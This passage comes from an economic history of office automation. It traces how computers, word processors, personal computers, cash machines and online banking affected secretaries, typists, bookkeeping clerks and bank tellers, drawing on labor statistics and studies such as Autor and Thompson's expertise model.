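Again, few people lost their jobs. Interviews and case studies suggested that insurers had relied on turnover, transfers and business growth to avoid layoffs. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected this to become harder as computers reached more departments and branch offices. It forecast that insurers' office employment would grow by only 5 to 10 percent in the ten years from 1965, after growing by 32 percent in the nine years to 1963. It also warned that insurance offices might no longer provide many openings each year for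 young women leaving high school. School counselors in towns that had relied on those openings might need to suggest other work. This is the clearest recognition in the Bureau's early studies that the losses would fall on people entering the workforce, after existing employees had largely avoided them.

The federal government was also a heavy user of computers. *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963) covers the first stages of the tax agency's changeover. The agency's later workload shows why counting the clerks a computer replaces can exaggerate the number of jobs lost. It processed more than 170 million tax returns in 1982, which would have been virtually impossible without computers, according to *Computer Technology At IRS* (1983), a staff report from GAO, Congress's auditor. The government would never have hired enough clerks to do all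 of that work by hand.

### Clerks and managers in the 1970s

By the 1970s computers had spread beyond a few hundred large offices, and economists could look for their effect across whole industries. Osterman (1986), in *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, used a national survey of computer installations by industry. He expected computers to replace clerks but also to create some work for them, because companies might produce more as costs fell and might reorganize in ways that required more people to handle and coordinate information.

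Osterman found that computers substantially reduced the employment of both clerks and managers between 1972 and 1978. Employment fell most in the first few years after a computer arrived and then partly recovered, and he took the recovery as support for his idea about reorganization. The timing also fits Autor and colleagues' finding that routine office work began to decline in the 1970s.

The effect on managers is harder to reconcile with the earlier studies, in which management staff chose who got the new jobs and often gained from the change. Weinberg had noticed that displaced supervisors were a problem to place, but only a few lost rank during his short follow-up. Osterman's results suggest that the losses later spread to higher ranks.

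Computers slowed the growth of clerical work as a whole in the 1970s but did not stop it, so many companies could adjust by hiring less, as the insurers had. Osterman's figures count jobs by industry and do not separate dismissals from reduced hiring.

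## Word processing, personal computers and the secretary

Mainframe computers took over bills, payrolls and premium notices but hardly touched letters and memos. To send a memo in the 1960s, a manager dictated it to his secretary, who took it down in shorthand, typed it, made copies, sent them out and filed one, as the journalist Manthorpe describes in *The case of the disappearing secretary*. She also answered his telephone, kept his diary and sorted his mail.

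From about 1970, word processors, which were at first typewriters with a memory, let companies move typing from secretaries to separate groups of operators. Desktop computers later let managers and professionals type for themselves. The number of typists was already falling in the 1970s, while the number of secretaries stayed high for much longer.

### IBM's plan for the personal secretary

In 1964 IBM began selling a typewriter that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. A typist backspaced and typed over mistakes, then put in a clean sheet, and the machine retyped the corrected page at about 175 words a minute. In 1972 the machine cost $7,875, too much for a company to buy one for every secretary.

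IBM promoted these machines under the name "word processing", which at first meant a way of organizing an office. Managers would dictate by telephone to a central recorder, and operators in a typing center would type all day. A smaller number of administrative secretaries would do the other secretarial work, each for several managers.

*Workers Face Office Automation* (1981), a *Science for the People* article adapted from a report by Working Women, a national association of office workers, describes a plan to eliminate the personal secretary. Personal secretaries had the most varied and highest-paid clerical jobs. IBM gave "soaring clerical wages" as a major reason to automate, noting that the average secretary's pay had risen 68 percent between 1965 and 1975.

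Working Women replied that the cost of living had risen by 86 percent between 1967 and 1977. The two periods do not match, so the comparison is rough, but secretaries' pay probably did little more than keep up with prices. Employers, though, were comparing that pay with the cost of a machine, and computing was quickly getting cheaper, so a secretary could look expensive next to a word processor even if she was no better off than ten years earlier.

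Faster typing alone would not have saved much labor. Walter Kleinschrod, who edited the trade magazine *Administrative Management* and campaigned for typing centers, cited findings that a secretary might spend 2 percent of her time taking dictation and 19 percent typing and proofreading. In an office with ten secretaries, typing and proofreading would take up about two full-time jobs, and a machine that doubled typing speed would save about one. To save more, the company had to make managers share secretaries for the other 79 percent of the work instead of having one each.

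### Work in a typing center

EDP Analyzer (1977), a computing newsletter, described a typical word processing center at Coast Federal, a California savings institution with 35 branches. A team from IBM and Coast Federal planned the center in January 1974. The team recommended five magnetic-card typewriters, a central dictation system, three "correspondence secretaries" and a supervisor, and expected the center to break even in its first year. Coast Federal gave the supervisor's job to a secretary from its training department and sent her on a one-week IBM course in Dallas.

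She gained rank, but the women who operated the machines generally did not. *A survey of word processing centers in the urban corridor of Virginia* found that most centers asked applicants to type 50 words a minute and did not require office experience. None required shorthand, which took months to master, according to Forked Lightning. Employers could therefore hire beginners for work that had been part of an experienced secretary's job.

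Pay rose far less than output. Studies cited by Working Women found that word processing equipment raised typing speed by 50 to 150 percent. In 1979, however, clerical workers who used video terminals earned on average only $7 a week more than conventional typists, and in many southern and southwestern cities they earned less. Working Women also reported that clerical workers in banking and insurance, two of the most automated industries, earned 8 to 19 percent less than the national average for their occupations. This is weaker evidence, because these industries may have paid less before they bought computers.

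Operators also lost status. A personal secretary's standing came from her boss's. Manthorpe's mother, a former secretary, told him that the "typing pool gave nothing". An operator in Evanston, Illinois, wrote to a trade magazine in the early 1970s that she earned the lowest salary in her office and spent the day facing a wall beside noisy machines. She said that two-thirds of the word processing staff had left within a year.

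Supervision became much closer because a supervisor could count the lines an operator typed, while a manager could not easily measure how well a secretary handled callers or organized his day. Kleinschrod recommended the timing methods and output standards that factories used. By 1981 some employers were starting to pay by the line, and later in the decade some used the computers to monitor operators.

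Some companies tried to force staff to use the new word processing centers. One removed every typewriter from its office floors over a weekend. The centers often disappointed managers, especially where the typing was complicated and varied. In 1975 an IBM vice president admitted to *Business Week* that the company had pushed centers on firms they might not suit. Another IBM vice president, William Laughlin, told the magazine that "people will adapt nicely to office systems if their arms are broken".

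Typing centers lasted because word processors were expensive. Those with full-page screens arrived in 1973 at $18,000 each, and a good word processor still cost about $10,000 in 1980. Law firms could justify the price most easily, since they produced long documents with many standard paragraphs and charged high hourly rates. More than two-thirds of law firms had word processing systems by 1982.

### Managers start typing

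IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, but for several years dedicated word processors remained better for office typing. By the mid-1980s personal computers were good enough and much cheaper. Companies could put one on a secretary's desk, and much of the typing moved from word processing centers back to departmental secretaries.

Managers and professionals then began to type for themselves. Sellers of office systems had wanted this since the late 1970s, reasoning that a machine that saved a manager's time was worth more than one that saved a typist's. Few managers cooperated at first. In one study of 21 firms in the early 1980s, word processing had changed managers' work in only three. Managers could refuse a new way of working more easily than typists could.

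Cheap computers, and later email, made typing easier for managers than dictating. A dictated letter went to the secretary and back, and each correction could mean retyping a page. A manager with a computer could correct a sentence while writing it, then send and file the message without paper. According to The Irish Times' *Memo to AI* (2026), typing lost its association with women's work when the typewriter became a computer keyboard.

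Bosses began doing their own typing at different times in different offices. Manthorpe's mother went on maternity leave in 1982 and found on her return that the bosses were typing, "seemingly overnight". She worked for a computer-leasing company, though, which was probably ahead of most. Sales of electronic typewriters kept growing until at least 1988. Peachey's *New technology sweeps away role of gatekeeper secretary* reports a British survey of 754 secretaries, taken when managers were moving to email and mobile phones, which found that three-quarters of bosses wrote most of their own letters.

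The personal computer made typing easy enough that managers no longer needed someone else to do it, so a tool that augmented one worker displaced another. Managers also took over much of the secretary's other work, and now arrange their own meetings, book their own flights and file their own receipts. Employment figures reflect the lost secretarial jobs but not the hours that managers spend on these tasks.

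The remaining secretaries typed less and coordinated more. In *New Technology and Office Tradition*, a 1987 study in *Computer Chips and Paper Clips*, the sociologist Mary Murphree described offices where several managers shared one secretary or relied on a small pool. Sharing could free a secretary from one man's moods, but it left her with several people competing for her time. In 1996 the British Institute for Employment Studies found that secretaries were typing less but employers expected much better quality and accuracy.

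The effect on pay is less clear. A third of the secretaries in Peachey's report said they were working longer hours than two years earlier because they had taken on other tasks. They typically reported working an extra unpaid day a week. If so, a secretary on a five-day salary was earning about a sixth less per hour than her contract implied. But these are the secretaries' own estimates, and they do not show whether salaries rose to reflect the new duties.

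### The number of typists and secretaries

The United States had more than 4 million secretaries in 1980, just over 4 percent of all workers, according to the National Research Council's *Recent Trends in Clerical Employment* (1987), by the economists Allan and Timothy Hunt. The Hunts adjusted census figures so that job titles meant the same thing from 1950 to 1980. Typing had been one of the fastest-growing clerical occupations in the 1950s and 1960s, but the number of typists fell by 23 percent in the 1970s, while typing centers were spreading. Stenographers, who specialized in shorthand, almost disappeared. The country had 2.3 secretaries for each stenographer in 1950 and 44 in 1980.

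The Hunts were cautious about blaming machines. Some typists may have become secretaries in name only, because job titles were becoming more general. Better dictation equipment reduced the need for stenographers, but so did changes in managers' habits. Official figures also count word processor operators together with typists, so it is hard to tell how many typists switched to word processors.

The combined number of typists and word processor operators later fell from about 250,000 around 2000 to about 45,000, according to Manthorpe, who used Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The number of secretaries fell later and less sharply. *Take a memo* (2022), an article on the Australian news site InQld, reports that the United States lost 1.6 million secretary and administrative assistant jobs after 2000. That figure is uncertain because the same article gives only 1.5 million secretaries in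 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the 1980 census figure.

In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,785,430 secretaries and administrative assistants, about 1.1 percent of the workforce. The bureau counts legal, medical and executive secretaries separately, so the fall from 4 million is smaller than it looks. Forked Lightning, which uses one definition throughout, estimates that secretaries and administrative assistants now make up about the same share of jobs as in 1920.

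Some secretarial work continued under other job titles. Manthorpe argues that many administrators now work in human resources, compliance or business operations. He does not estimate how many of these jobs went to former secretaries, and companies could have hired college graduates with no secretarial experience instead.

### Did the machines make clerical work less skilled?

Working Women's criticism of typing centers was part of a wider argument that began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that managers lower labor costs by reducing the skill that work requires. In his account, they split a varied job into simple parts, keep the decisions for a few people and hire cheaper workers to do the rest. An operator who typed from recordings all day had a less varied job than a secretary who wrote shorthand, typed, filed and dealt with callers.

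In a study of five large employers published in 1977, the sociologists Evelyn Glenn and Roslyn Feldberg found that clerical jobs became narrower and more mechanical after computers arrived, and that employers rarely promoted clerks into the new skilled jobs. Most clerks could move only sideways or down. Weinberg had likewise found in the 1950s that few displaced clerks moved into computer work. But Glenn and Feldberg also found that the proportion of low-level clerical jobs stayed the same, whereas Braverman's theory suggests it should have grown.

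Critics questioned both the theory and the history behind the deskilling thesis. *De-Skilling and Technological Change*, a chapter in a book about British clerks, argues that managers who buy machines usually want to employ fewer people and give little thought to how skilled the remaining jobs are. If a machine removes the simplest jobs, the average skill of the workers who are left rises even if no one's work has changed.

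The chapter also argues that historians have romanticized the Victorian clerk. Many nineteenth-century offices relied on copyists, casual workers paid by the piece, whose work was simpler than a modern typist's. On the Great Western Railway, average clerical pay more than doubled between 1870 and 1933 after adjusting for inflation. This is good evidence against a long decline in clerical work, but it ends before the first word processor, and the chapter accepts that clerks may have lost some skill after the Second World War.

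Changes in job titles also make it harder to measure skill. *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988) found that the apparent decline in clerical work was better explained by changes in how employers divided occupations. If a company retitles its most senior secretaries "administrators", for example, the average skill of its secretaries falls even though nobody's work has changed. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticized the methods behind deskilling theory, particularly in studies of computerized clerical work.

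Some secretaries thought the machines had improved their jobs. In 1989 The Christian Science Monitor interviewed Pat Kennedy, a secretary for 36 years and assistant to the president of a Boston real estate firm. She called word processing the biggest change of her career and said it allowed her to do much more. She still took dictation by hand. But Kennedy had kept a senior post, and interviews with working secretaries exclude those who had already left their jobs.

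Both sides were probably right about part of the job. Typing centers gave operators narrower work and closer supervision, whatever happened to clerical work as a whole. When managers later took over the typing, the remaining secretaries kept the tasks that required more judgment, such as organizing meetings and prioritizing requests. Employers kept raising the skill requirements for office jobs after 2007. But better jobs on average did not necessarily help the women who had held the old ones, since an employer could replace two typists with one well-qualified administrator.

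### Younger women choose other jobs

*Time*'s "Rebel Secretaries" reported in the early 1970s, before computers reached the desktop, that many young women refused to become secretaries because the job was not changing quickly enough. The National Secretaries Association estimated that about half of its 28,000 members saw secretarial work as a step toward something better. *Time* found relatively few offices where employers were treating secretaries as administrative assistants.

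The share of working women in clerical jobs rose from about 27 percent in 1950 to just over 35 percent in 1980, though very little of the increase came after 1970, according to the National Research Council. That share has since fallen by more than half. Over the same decades, far more women went to college. They earned about 43 percent of American bachelor's degrees in 1970 and about 57 percent in 2000.

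Myong (2021), in *Gender Divergence in Premarket Skill Acquisition and Wage Inequality*, compared Americans who were in their teens or early twenties in 1979 with Americans who were in their teens in 1997. From the first group to the second, the skills women brought to their first jobs improved substantially more than men's, at every level of pay. Among college graduates, women's chances of working in well-paid professional and managerial occupations improved after 1980, while men's got worse.

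In *Explaining women's success*, Black and Spitz-Oener (2010) used West German data on the tasks people did at work. They found that women's routine work fell sharply compared with men's, while women's analytical work and work with other people increased. These changes explained a substantial part of the narrowing of the gender pay gap. Black and Spitz-Oener concluded that technology, including computers, caused at least some of the fall in routine work.

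Laws against discrimination in hiring and other changes in the same period also opened professional jobs to women. A woman who chose accounting over secretarial work had not really lost an opening. The loss of secretarial openings was more likely to hurt a woman who left high school with good typing skills and no plans for college, because secretarial work had been one of the better-paid jobs open to her. Figures for women as a whole combine the two groups.

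### The secretaries already in the job

Black and Spitz-Oener compared the women who were working at different dates rather than following the same women over time. If ten secretaries lose their jobs and never work again while ten younger women become accountants, the average working woman does less routine work and earns more, although none of the secretaries has gained anything. The pay gap between men and women may even narrow, because it is calculated only from people who have jobs, which excludes the ten former secretaries.

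The other sources also did not track individual secretaries from the typewriter to whatever they did next. The censuses counted secretaries every ten years, Myong compared two generations, and the surveys reached only secretaries who still had the job. These sources therefore cannot show how many secretaries were dismissed, how many moved to other work and how many retired when they had planned to.

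Employers could have made most of the cuts by attrition. The number of typists fell from 250,000 to 45,000 over about 25 years, or roughly 7 percent a year. In the offices Weinberg studied in the 1950s, about 10 percent of employees left each year. If typists left at that rate, companies could have avoided dismissals by not replacing most of those who left. But a national average would not show whether a whole typing center closed in one week, and older typists probably left less often than young ones. Manthorpe writes that many secretaries lost their jobs but gives no figure.

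The evidence on age, education and race is also thin. Women who still do clerical work are somewhat older than average, which is consistent with younger women having stopped entering the job. In 1986 a National Research Council panel expected minority women, older women and those with little education or training to have the most difficulty if their clerical jobs disappeared. It also thought new entrants might struggle to find entry-level jobs. The panel had no later records to check these expectations against.

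Some secretaries did well in other work. Manthorpe's mother hated secretarial work, moved into computer sales as the market boomed and did well in several later jobs. She was fairly young, and her employer was in the industry that was replacing secretaries. A 55-year-old personal secretary without a degree, whose skills included shorthand and a detailed knowledge of one manager's affairs, had much less to offer a new employer. She resembles the workers whose earnings fell most in Kogan and Papanikolaou's study.

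## Bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers

Desktop computers changed the work of bookkeeping clerks. A spreadsheet recalculates a whole table when someone changes one figure, and accounting software can post an invoice to every account it affects. In banks, cash machines began to pay out money and take deposits in the 1970s. Machines took over routine tasks in both jobs, but the number of bookkeeping clerks fell after 1980, while the number of bank tellers held steady for decades and then dropped sharply.

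### Bookkeeping clerks and accountants

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) uses census data to estimate that the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives higher figures, partly because it counts jobs rather than people. It forecast a loss of 25,200 bookkeeping jobs, or 1.5 percent, from 2016 to 2026, which implies a total of about 1.7 million in 2016. It counted 1.53 million in 2025. Unless the definition changed, the occupation lost several times as many jobs in nine years as the Bureau had expected in ten. The Bureau had already allowed for phones and cloud services that record transactions clerks used to type in.

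Accountants and auditors, who examine and interpret the records that bookkeeping clerks keep, now slightly outnumber the clerks. Accountants and auditors held 1.58 million jobs in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to gain 72,800 more by 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping clerk jobs to fall by 85,600 by 2035. In May 2025 the median accountant earned $83,680 a year and the median bookkeeping clerk earned $50,670.

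Few bookkeeping clerks probably became accountants, although no source here followed individual clerks. An accountant usually needs a bachelor's degree, and a certified public accountant needs 150 semester hours of college courses, more than a standard four-year degree. Bookkeeping clerks typically have some college education but no degree. The Bureau notes that some clerks get junior accounting posts and work their way up. But a 50-year-old clerk would have to study for years to qualify for a job that a new graduate can enter directly.

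The economist James Bessen found the same kind of shift across the economy in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). Occupations that use computers have grown faster than others since 1980, partly by taking work from other occupations. An accountant whose software posts the entries needs fewer clerks, much as a manager who types needs fewer secretaries.

Most of the decline could have come through attrition. The Bureau expects employers to fill about 144,100 bookkeeping vacancies a year until 2035, all to replace people who leave, while the occupation shrinks by fewer than 9,000 jobs a year. According to Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*, the average clerk in 2024 was 49 years old, and 86.5 percent of clerks were women. Given that average age, employers have probably hired few young clerks for some time. Some clerks may still lose their jobs suddenly,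 for example when a small firm buys new software and dismisses its only bookkeeper.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Accounting clerks' inflation-adjusted pay rose 39 percent between 1980 and 2018, even as their numbers fell. This is odd if software simply reduced demand for their work. In the task model, workers who lose tasks to a machine should earn less unless the machine makes them productive enough at their remaining tasks to compensate. Autor and Thompson argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks the machine takes.

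Autor and Thompson define expertise as the ability to do a particular task, such as checking stock against the accounts. Because not everyone has this ability, jobs that require it pay more and fewer people can do them. Autor and Thompson also assume that tasks come in bundles, so each worker must be able to do every task in the job that the machine does not. For example, professionals who travel file their own expense claims because only they know what each receipt was for.

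If a machine does a job's simple tasks, workers spend more time on the difficult ones. They produce and earn more, but people who could do only the simple tasks no longer qualify. If the machine does the difficult tasks instead, almost anyone can do what remains, so more people enter the job and pay falls.

In their model each worker has an expertise level e between 0 and 1, and each occupation has a level φ, set by its hardest task. Machines can do every expert task up to a level I, which rises over time. A worker can enter an occupation if e is at least φ, or if I has reached φ, because machines then do all the tasks that required expertise. While I is below φ, the share of the occupation's tasks that machines do is

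I / (θ(1 − φ) + φ)

where θ sets the amount of ordinary work, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines cannot.

Suppose φ is 0.6 and θ is 1.5. When I is 0.3, machines do a quarter of the tasks and only the most expert 40 percent of workers can do the job. As I rises towards 0.6, the machines' share approaches half and pay keeps rising. When I reaches 0.6, the job no longer requires expertise, so employment jumps and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. Further automation then slowly reduces employment. Pay is therefore highest just before machines can do the last expert task, so rising pay does not mean a job is safe.

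### Measuring expertise

To test this, Autor and Thompson used vocabulary to measure expertise in every occupation. Specialists use words that are rare in ordinary writing and appear mostly in one field. "Elasticity", for example, nearly always comes from economics, while "pernicious" is also uncommon but appears in law, medicine and literature. Autor and Thompson scored each word in the government's descriptions of job tasks for rarity and concentration in one field, averaged the scores for each task, and then averaged the tasks in each occupation.

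The method makes some obvious mistakes. It scores "mop" as a fairly expert word because people seldom write it. It also underrates managers, whose official descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Autor and Thompson corrected some errors with a list of 3,000 words that most nine- and ten-year-olds know. Despite the remaining errors, a one-standard-deviation increase in expertise was associated with about 18 percent higher pay in 1980 and 36 percent higher pay in 2018. Among workers with similar education, the gap was 14 percent in 1980 and 18 percent in 2018. Within clerical work it was only about 8 percent, so the score is less useful for explaining pay differences among clerks.

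They then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, using a language model's numerical representation of each sentence to match tasks worded differently in the two lists. For example, file clerks had lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems. Losing simple tasks raised the job's average expertise by 0.23 standard deviations, but gaining even simpler ones lowered it by 0.28, leaving it about the same as before.

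Pay rose and employment fell in occupations where the remaining work came to require more expertise, while pay fell and employment rose where it came to require less. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, although their pay did not fall.

Employers may change a job's tasks for reasons unrelated to computers. Autor and Thompson therefore used only the 1977 descriptions to calculate how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Occupations predicted to lose expertise did lose it over the next four decades, and their pay fell. Those predicted to gain expertise had rising pay and a falling share of employment. This is stronger evidence than the simple comparison because later events could not have influenced the 1977 descriptions.

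### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson's main example compares two clerical jobs that both involved many routine tasks in 1980:

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |
| Average hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
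| Average hourly pay after inflation, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

Computers took over much of the basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks to solve problems and make decisions that require training. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required the most knowledge, such as computing prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. The inventory job became "more accessible but less lucrative" (Autor and Thompson 2026, *Beyond Job Displacement*). Inventory clerks earned more per hour than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less by 2018.

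Inventory clerks' pay fell as their numbers grew. This fits better with employers hiring from a larger pool of people than with warehouse demand alone, which should have raised pay as employers competed for workers. Online retailers' new warehouses could still explain much of the growth in jobs without any change in expertise. Weaker unions or a lower minimum wage after inflation could also have held pay down.

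The model explains less of the fall in the number of accounting clerks. In the model, employment in an occupation that keeps its expert tasks stays the same and falls only relative to other jobs, but the number of accounting clerks fell by a third. Autor and Thompson accept that clerks may have become so productive that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted and needed fewer clerks, qualified or not.

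Average pay can also rise just because low-paid people have left, as it could for working women when secretaries lost their jobs. If an office has six junior clerks on $12 an hour and four senior clerks on $20, the average is $15.20. If software then replaces three of the juniors, the average rises to about $16.60, even though nobody got a raise. This probably explains some of the 39 percent increase.

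The losses in bookkeeping probably fell on people with modest qualifications who would once have found a junior job, while those in inventory work probably fell on experienced clerks whose knowledge of prices and stock rules no longer earned them extra pay. Newcomers who could now get inventory jobs gained if their alternatives were worse.

### Check processing on two floors of one bank

Autor and Thompson's argument depends on the remaining tasks staying together in one job, but employers can also split them up. Autor, Levy and Murnane studied a large American bank that split tasks up in one department and combined them in another. They described the results in *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), which calls the bank Cabot Bank, and in an article for the Boston Fed. In 1994 the bank introduced check imaging, which photographs each check so that any clerk can see it on a screen, and software that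 reads the amounts.

In the downstairs deposit department, proof machine operators had done the whole job. They removed staples, typed in the amount of each check, added up the deposit and traced any errors. Cabot's managers followed a plan from the equipment supplier and divided this work into specialized jobs. Check preparers, who removed staples and turned checks the right way round, earned $9.51 an hour, about 5 percent less than proof machine operators had earned. Image balancers, who traced errors on screen, earned about $11, or 10 percent more than the operators had. The fastest keyers, who typed in amounts that the software could not read, earned $13.50.

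Most proof machine operators became image balancers after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. Clerks fared much worse in the 1950s, when companies filled most of the new computer jobs with other people. The worst-paid job was the only one that any newcomer could do.

The exceptions department, upstairs, handled overdrafts, stopped payments and suspicious signatures. Before 1994 each clerk dealt with one type of problem, and three clerks might search for the same paper check. Managers asked the staff what irritated them about the work, then gave each clerk 80 hours of training and responsibility for all the problems on a set of accounts. The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs".

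The bank's exceptions department had needed 650 people to handle 65,000 exceptions a day. It needed 530 after the reorganization and 470 a year after imaging arrived. Two-thirds of the reduction therefore came from dividing the work differently, which the bank could in principle have done without the new technology. About 30 percent of the staff, or nearly 200 people, left each year, so managers could cut 180 posts without layoffs. Almost all of those posts had belonged to people whose education ended with high school.

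Most of the clerks who stayed moved up a pay grade after training. Average pay for nonsupervisory staff rose from $10.64 an hour in 1988 to $13.50 in 1998, but consumer prices rose by more than a third in that decade, so the average clerk may not have been better off. The period also began six years before imaging arrived, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the change. Gains in status and prospects were clearer. The share of staff in jobs requiring independent judgment or supervision rose from 20 to 35 percent, and the top of one common pay grade rose from $26,300 a year in 1993 to $37,100 in 1998.

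The two departments had the same employer and technology, and their workers were mostly women with a high school education. Managers' choices explain much of why the resulting jobs differed, but the work itself also differed. Combining tasks saved a great deal of time upstairs because different clerks had been searching for the same checks. Downstairs, it would have wasted fast typists' time on removing staples.

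The deposit department avoided layoffs through growth instead. The number of workers it needed per million checks fell from 67 to 53, so it had to process 26 percent more checks to keep the same staff busy. The bank's volume grew far more than that, from 1 million checks a day in 1988 to 2.8 million in 1998. But Cabot's growth came mostly from buying smaller banks, whose own clerks had presumably processed those checks before. Cabot's staff may have kept their jobs partly because clerks at the banks it bought lost theirs.

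### Cash machines and bank branches

In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) explained why cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. Between 1988 and 2004, he wrote, the number of tellers in the average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. A branch became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. The effect on jobs depends on a simple multiplication:

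teller jobs = branches × tellers per branch

A city with 100 bank branches and 20 tellers in each has 2,000 tellers. If the number of tellers per branch falls to 13 and the number of branches rises to 143, the city has 1,859 tellers, or 7 percent fewer. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep all 2,000 jobs, because 20 divided by 13 is 1.54. In general, if a machine removes a share s of the labor needed for each unit of output, output must grow by s/(1 − s) to keep employment the same.

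Nationally, branch growth came closer to offsetting the fall in tellers per branch. The Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007* lists 47,000 branches in 1988 and 71,000 in 2004, an increase of 51 percent. If staffing per branch fell everywhere as it did in the cities, teller jobs would have dropped by about 2 percent. According to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. The total workforce grew much faster, so tellers became a smaller share of it.

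Bessen's staffing figures may not describe tellers alone, because commercial banks' urban branches also averaged about 20 employees of all kinds in 1988 and a little over 13 in 2004. More than half of that fall had happened by 1994, when the country had 109,000 cash machines, fewer than a third as many as in 2004. Back-office computers and other cost savings probably account for some of the fall.

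It is also doubtful that cash machines caused most of the new branches. Federal Reserve figures show that the number of branches grew by about 2.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, when the number of machines doubled, and at almost exactly the same rate between 1995 and 2004, when the number of machines tripled. If banks had opened them mainly because the machines made branches cheaper, growth should have sped up. A larger, richer population and looser limits on where banks could open branches would have added some anyway.

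The arithmetic holds whatever caused the growth. Bessen's other example is weaving, in which nineteenth-century machines removed 98 percent of the labor in a yard of cloth. Factories would have had to make 50 times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers, yet the number of weavers rose. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Bessen adds that employment can grow this way only while a job is partly automated, because once machines do all of it, extra demand creates no work for people.

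### Online banking and the fall in tellers

Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, but customers still had reasons to visit them. Online and mobile banking removed many of those reasons. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* describes how Check 21, a law Congress passed in 2003, helped make it possible for customers to deposit a check by photographing it with a phone. Branches did not close immediately, and Brookings counted slightly more of them in 2017 than in 2007.

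The number of tellers has since fallen by about a third. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that banks would cut 41,800 teller jobs between 2016 and 2026, or 8.3 percent, which implies about 504,000 tellers in 2016. In 2025 it counted 339,200, so the loss was already about four times as large as forecast. It expects banks to cut another 44,700 teller jobs by 2035.

The number of branches and the number of tellers per branch both now seem to be falling. eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, a blog post by a company that sells hiring tests, cites a Federal Reserve study for a 19 percent fall in branches between 2014 and 2024. If that is right, a loss of a third of tellers implies roughly 17 percent fewer tellers in each remaining branch, though the periods do not match exactly. The Bureau also expects video kiosks to reduce staffing further by letting one teller serve customers at several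 branches.

Bessen was right that cash machines had not reduced the number of tellers by the time he wrote, but the machines automated part of the teller's work while demand for branches was growing. His example is a poor guide to what happens when a later technology reduces demand for the service itself.

Tellers' pay also gives little support to the idea that automation left them with more valuable work. Bessen described tellers as part of a "relationship banking team" that sold services to customers. In Autor and Thompson's scores, however, tellers rank low in expertise even among clerical workers. Their median pay in 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all workers. The best-paid tenth of tellers earned more than $49,680, while the best-paid tenth of bookkeeping clerks earned more than $74,550. Bessen found that in office jobs generally, pay had grown much faster for the top tenth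 than for the typical worker.

Banks could have made most of the recent cuts without dismissing anyone, by not replacing tellers who left. Teller employment fell by a little over 4 percent a year from 2016 to 2025. The Bureau expects departures to create about 26,800 openings a year over the next decade, more than 8 percent of the workforce, even after banks cut jobs. The figures do not show how many tellers lost their jobs when a particular branch closed, or whether the bank offered them work elsewhere.

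Job postings for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010, about twice as fast as employment, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. A new teller needs only a high school diploma and short on-the-job training, and most tellers in 2024 had no bachelor's degree, according to Data USA's *Tellers*. Some tellers have traditionally moved up to become loan officers, who earn a median of $76,690, but employers now typically expect new loan officers to have a degree.

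## Forecasts of clerical decline made in the 1980s

The more pessimistic forecasters of the 1980s overestimated clerical job losses, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics has recently underestimated how many tellers and bookkeeping clerks employers would cut. Word processors and personal computers were reaching offices in the 1980s, and Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, pointed out that the number of clerical workers fell between 1981 and 1982, the only clear fall in 25 years. The fall coincided with the deepest recession since the 1930s, so it was not possible to tell from the figures alone whether computers had caused it.

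Over the next few years, several groups of researchers tried to predict how many clerical jobs would remain by 1995 or 2000 and who would be worst affected. Some based their forecasts on what the new machines could do, and others on how employment had been changing.

### Working from what machines could do

Leontief and Duchin (1986), in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, produced the most striking numbers. The two New York University economists used an input-output model, which is a table of what each industry buys from the others and how much labor of each kind it needs. They took the Bureau's forecast of what Americans would buy and worked back to what each industry would have to produce. The number of jobs then follows from a multiplication:

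clerical jobs = output × clerical labor per unit of output

*Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists the assumptions about secretaries that Leontief and Duchin made in the 1984 version of their forecast. They assumed that by 2000 word processing would affect 70 percent of secretaries and 80 percent of those secretaries' working time, and would save 80 percent of that time. Multiplying these figures gives a saving of 45 percent of all secretarial labor. Similar assumptions about other office equipment save another 12 percent. An office with 100 secretaries in 1977 would therefore need about 43 to do the same work in 2000.

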